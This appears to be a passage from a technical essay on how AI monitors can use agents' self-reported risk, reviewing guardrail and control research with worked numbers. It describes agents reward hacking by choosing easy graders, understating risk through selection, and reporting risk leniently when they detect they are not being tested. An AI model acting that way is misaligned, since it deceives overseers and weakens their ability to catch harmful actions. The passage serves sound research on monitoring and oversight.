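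To get an answer, the user has to assume a limit on how different the hidden cases are. Mansouri's limit is the largest factor, Γ, by which the odds of a bad outcome may differ between hidden and observed cases that look alike. For example, suppose the actions a monitor approves cause outages 1% of the time and Γ is 5. Blocked actions would then have a risk between 0.2% and 4.8%. If the monitor blocks half of all actions, the average risk over all of them is between 0.6% and 2.9%. More data on approved actions would make the 1% more precise but would hardly narrow this range, and the user has to get Γ from outside the records.

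Mansouri also assumes that every kind of case has some chance of being observed. If reported risk is one of the features that define a kind of case, a strict approval threshold violates this assumption, because the monitor blocks every action with a high reported risk and never sees its outcome. To observe such outcomes, the monitor would have to run some of these actions in a sandbox, or let a few go ahead where an outage would do little damage.

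Mansouri ranks hidden outcomes for investigation by how much ambiguity each would remove per unit of cost. An outcome ranks high if its probability is very uncertain and the size of the loss depends strongly on it. In experiments that hid known loan repayments, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity about losses above a fixed cut-off. Recovering the same number at random removed 16%.

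A monitor could use this ranking to decide which blocked actions to run in a sandbox. The gain would probably be smaller than with the loans, whose real outcomes were recorded. A sandbox only imitates the outcome and may share the errors of the simulator that produced the original report.

### A guardrail built on plausible theories

Test runs say little about dangers that have not yet occurred. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that uses theories about how the world works. They compare it to a committee whose members each hold a different theory, one of which is correct. Nobody knows which, but the highest risk that any member predicts can't be below the prediction of the correct theory. Since some theories are much less plausible than others, the guardrail ignores the least plausible ones:

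1. It gives each theory a prior probability and updates it using the data.
2. It goes through the theories from the most to the least probable, and keeps each one that has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the more probable ones.
3. It takes the highest risk that any of these theories predicts for the proposed action, and blocks the action if that risk is above the threshold.

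Suppose three theories have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and predict risks of 1%, 4% and 50%. With α at 0.05, the guardrail keeps all three and uses 50%. With α at 0.2, it drops the third theory and uses 4%. The probability-weighted average over all three theories is 6.8%, so a guardrail meant to be cautious can use a lower risk estimate than the average.

If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the risk of any action. Because this guarantee covers all actions at once, an agent can search through any number of them without weakening it. But the guarantee rests on three assumptions that are hard to satisfy outside a toy problem: the true theory is on the list, someone has defined harm, and the program can compute the probabilities.

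Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a game with ten actions, each with a noisy reward. If a reward exceeded a fixed limit, the game "exploded" and ended, so an agent seeking high rewards tended to choose dangerous actions. There were 1,024 equally likely theories about the rewards, so a 95% guarantee needs an α below about 0.00005. Over 10,000 games of up to 25 steps, a guardrail with α near zero blocked almost every action and earned little reward. With α near 1, it rarely blocked anything and the game often exploded. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average over all theories.

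At large values of α, the guardrail overestimated the true risk much more often than the theory guaranteed, but the overestimates came from less dangerous actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, its estimate was usually too low, so its overall accuracy was misleading. The agent in this test picked actions at random, so selection did not cause the underestimates. An agent that preferred actions with low estimates could make the underestimates worse. A monitor should therefore check its risk estimates separately for dangerous actions.

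The experiment also shows how risks add up over a task. If every step carries a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps is 93%. Even at 1% per step, it is 22%. A monitor that approves one action at a time therefore also needs a limit on the risk of the whole task.

*CIVeX* (2026) applies similar reasoning to language agents that operate software. It evaluates an action under several causal models and approves it only if every model's lower limit on the benefit is at least zero. If the true model is among them, a harmful action can pass only when that model's limit is wrong, so adding models doesn't raise the error rate. If a single favourable model were enough for approval, the method would need a Bonferroni correction for the number of models. Like the guardrails discussed earlier, this method limits the chance of approving a harmful action, but not the share of approved actions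 that are harmful.

A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), proposes training a separate model to predict harm, without ever rewarding a prediction for its effects on the world. Before releasing an answer or an action, the system compares its predicted log-odds of harm with those of doing nothing, and withholds it if the difference is too large. If doing nothing has a 1% risk and the action a 2% risk, the difference is 0.7. The safety argument covers a predictor that might develop goals of its own, but not honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Such mistakes can still cause selection bias, so if an agent consults the predictor about many actions and chooses the one with the lowest estimate, that estimate could be too low.

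### What an uncorrected report can still do

Self-reported risk is easy to get because nobody has to run anything. The agent may also have information that is unavailable to any outside check. It might have noticed unfamiliar files in a folder it is about to delete, or guessed a setting that the instructions left out.

Reported risks can also rank actions correctly when the values themselves are wrong. *SPLASH* (2026), which looks for security flaws in generated code, proves that picking the program with the lowest risk score depends only on the order of the scores within a task, so any distortion that keeps this order leaves the choice unchanged. An agent that reports a third of the true risk for every action still picks the safest one. But it would report a 2% risk as 0.67%, and a rule that blocks actions above 1% would approve the action. The result also doesn't cover comparisons between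 tasks, since the distortion may differ from one task to the next.

A risk score can help decide which actions to check first even if it is inaccurate as a probability. In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) predicted when agents would cheat in a text-based household game, for example by choosing an easy grader. They used signals from inside the models, in some versions combined with facts about the situation, rather than the agents' own reports. The 20% of steps with the highest scores came just before 60% to 68% of the cheating. Cheating followed only about 2.5% of all steps, so it followed roughly one in 12 of these high-scoring steps. For a broader class of bad actions, the high-scoring steps came just before only 20% to 31% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from choosing steps at random.

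High risk reports often deserve more trust than low ones, because selection and self-attribution both tend to lower the reported figure and so are unlikely to explain a high one. For example, suppose every available action has a 1% risk in half of an agent's tasks and a 3% risk in the other half, and the agent tests each action 100 times. The table gives the chance that a task is of the riskier kind, given what the agent reports.

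| Report | One action tested | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| No outages | 12% | 28% |
| At least one outage | 60% | 98% |

When the agent has picked the best of ten actions, a report of no outages is less reassuring than it would be for a single action, but a report of any outage is nearly conclusive evidence that the action is risky. A monitor can therefore use the agent's report to raise its own risk estimate, but not to lower it. If the monitor's fresh estimate is 0.5% and the agent reports 5%, the monitor sends the action to review. If the numbers are reversed, the monitor keeps its 5% estimate.

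This rule has exceptions. A high report carries little information if the agent labels nearly everything as dangerous or if its instructions require high reports. The rule may also stop working if developers train the agent to get its actions approved, because that training would reward low reports.

The monitor also can't assume that an agent reports risk the same way in tests as in real use. Bengio and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. An agent might report risks carefully in what looks like a test and more leniently in real use. A correction based on the tests would then be too small. To check for this, the monitor can present the same proposed action in a recognisable test and in a copy of a real task, and compare the two reports.
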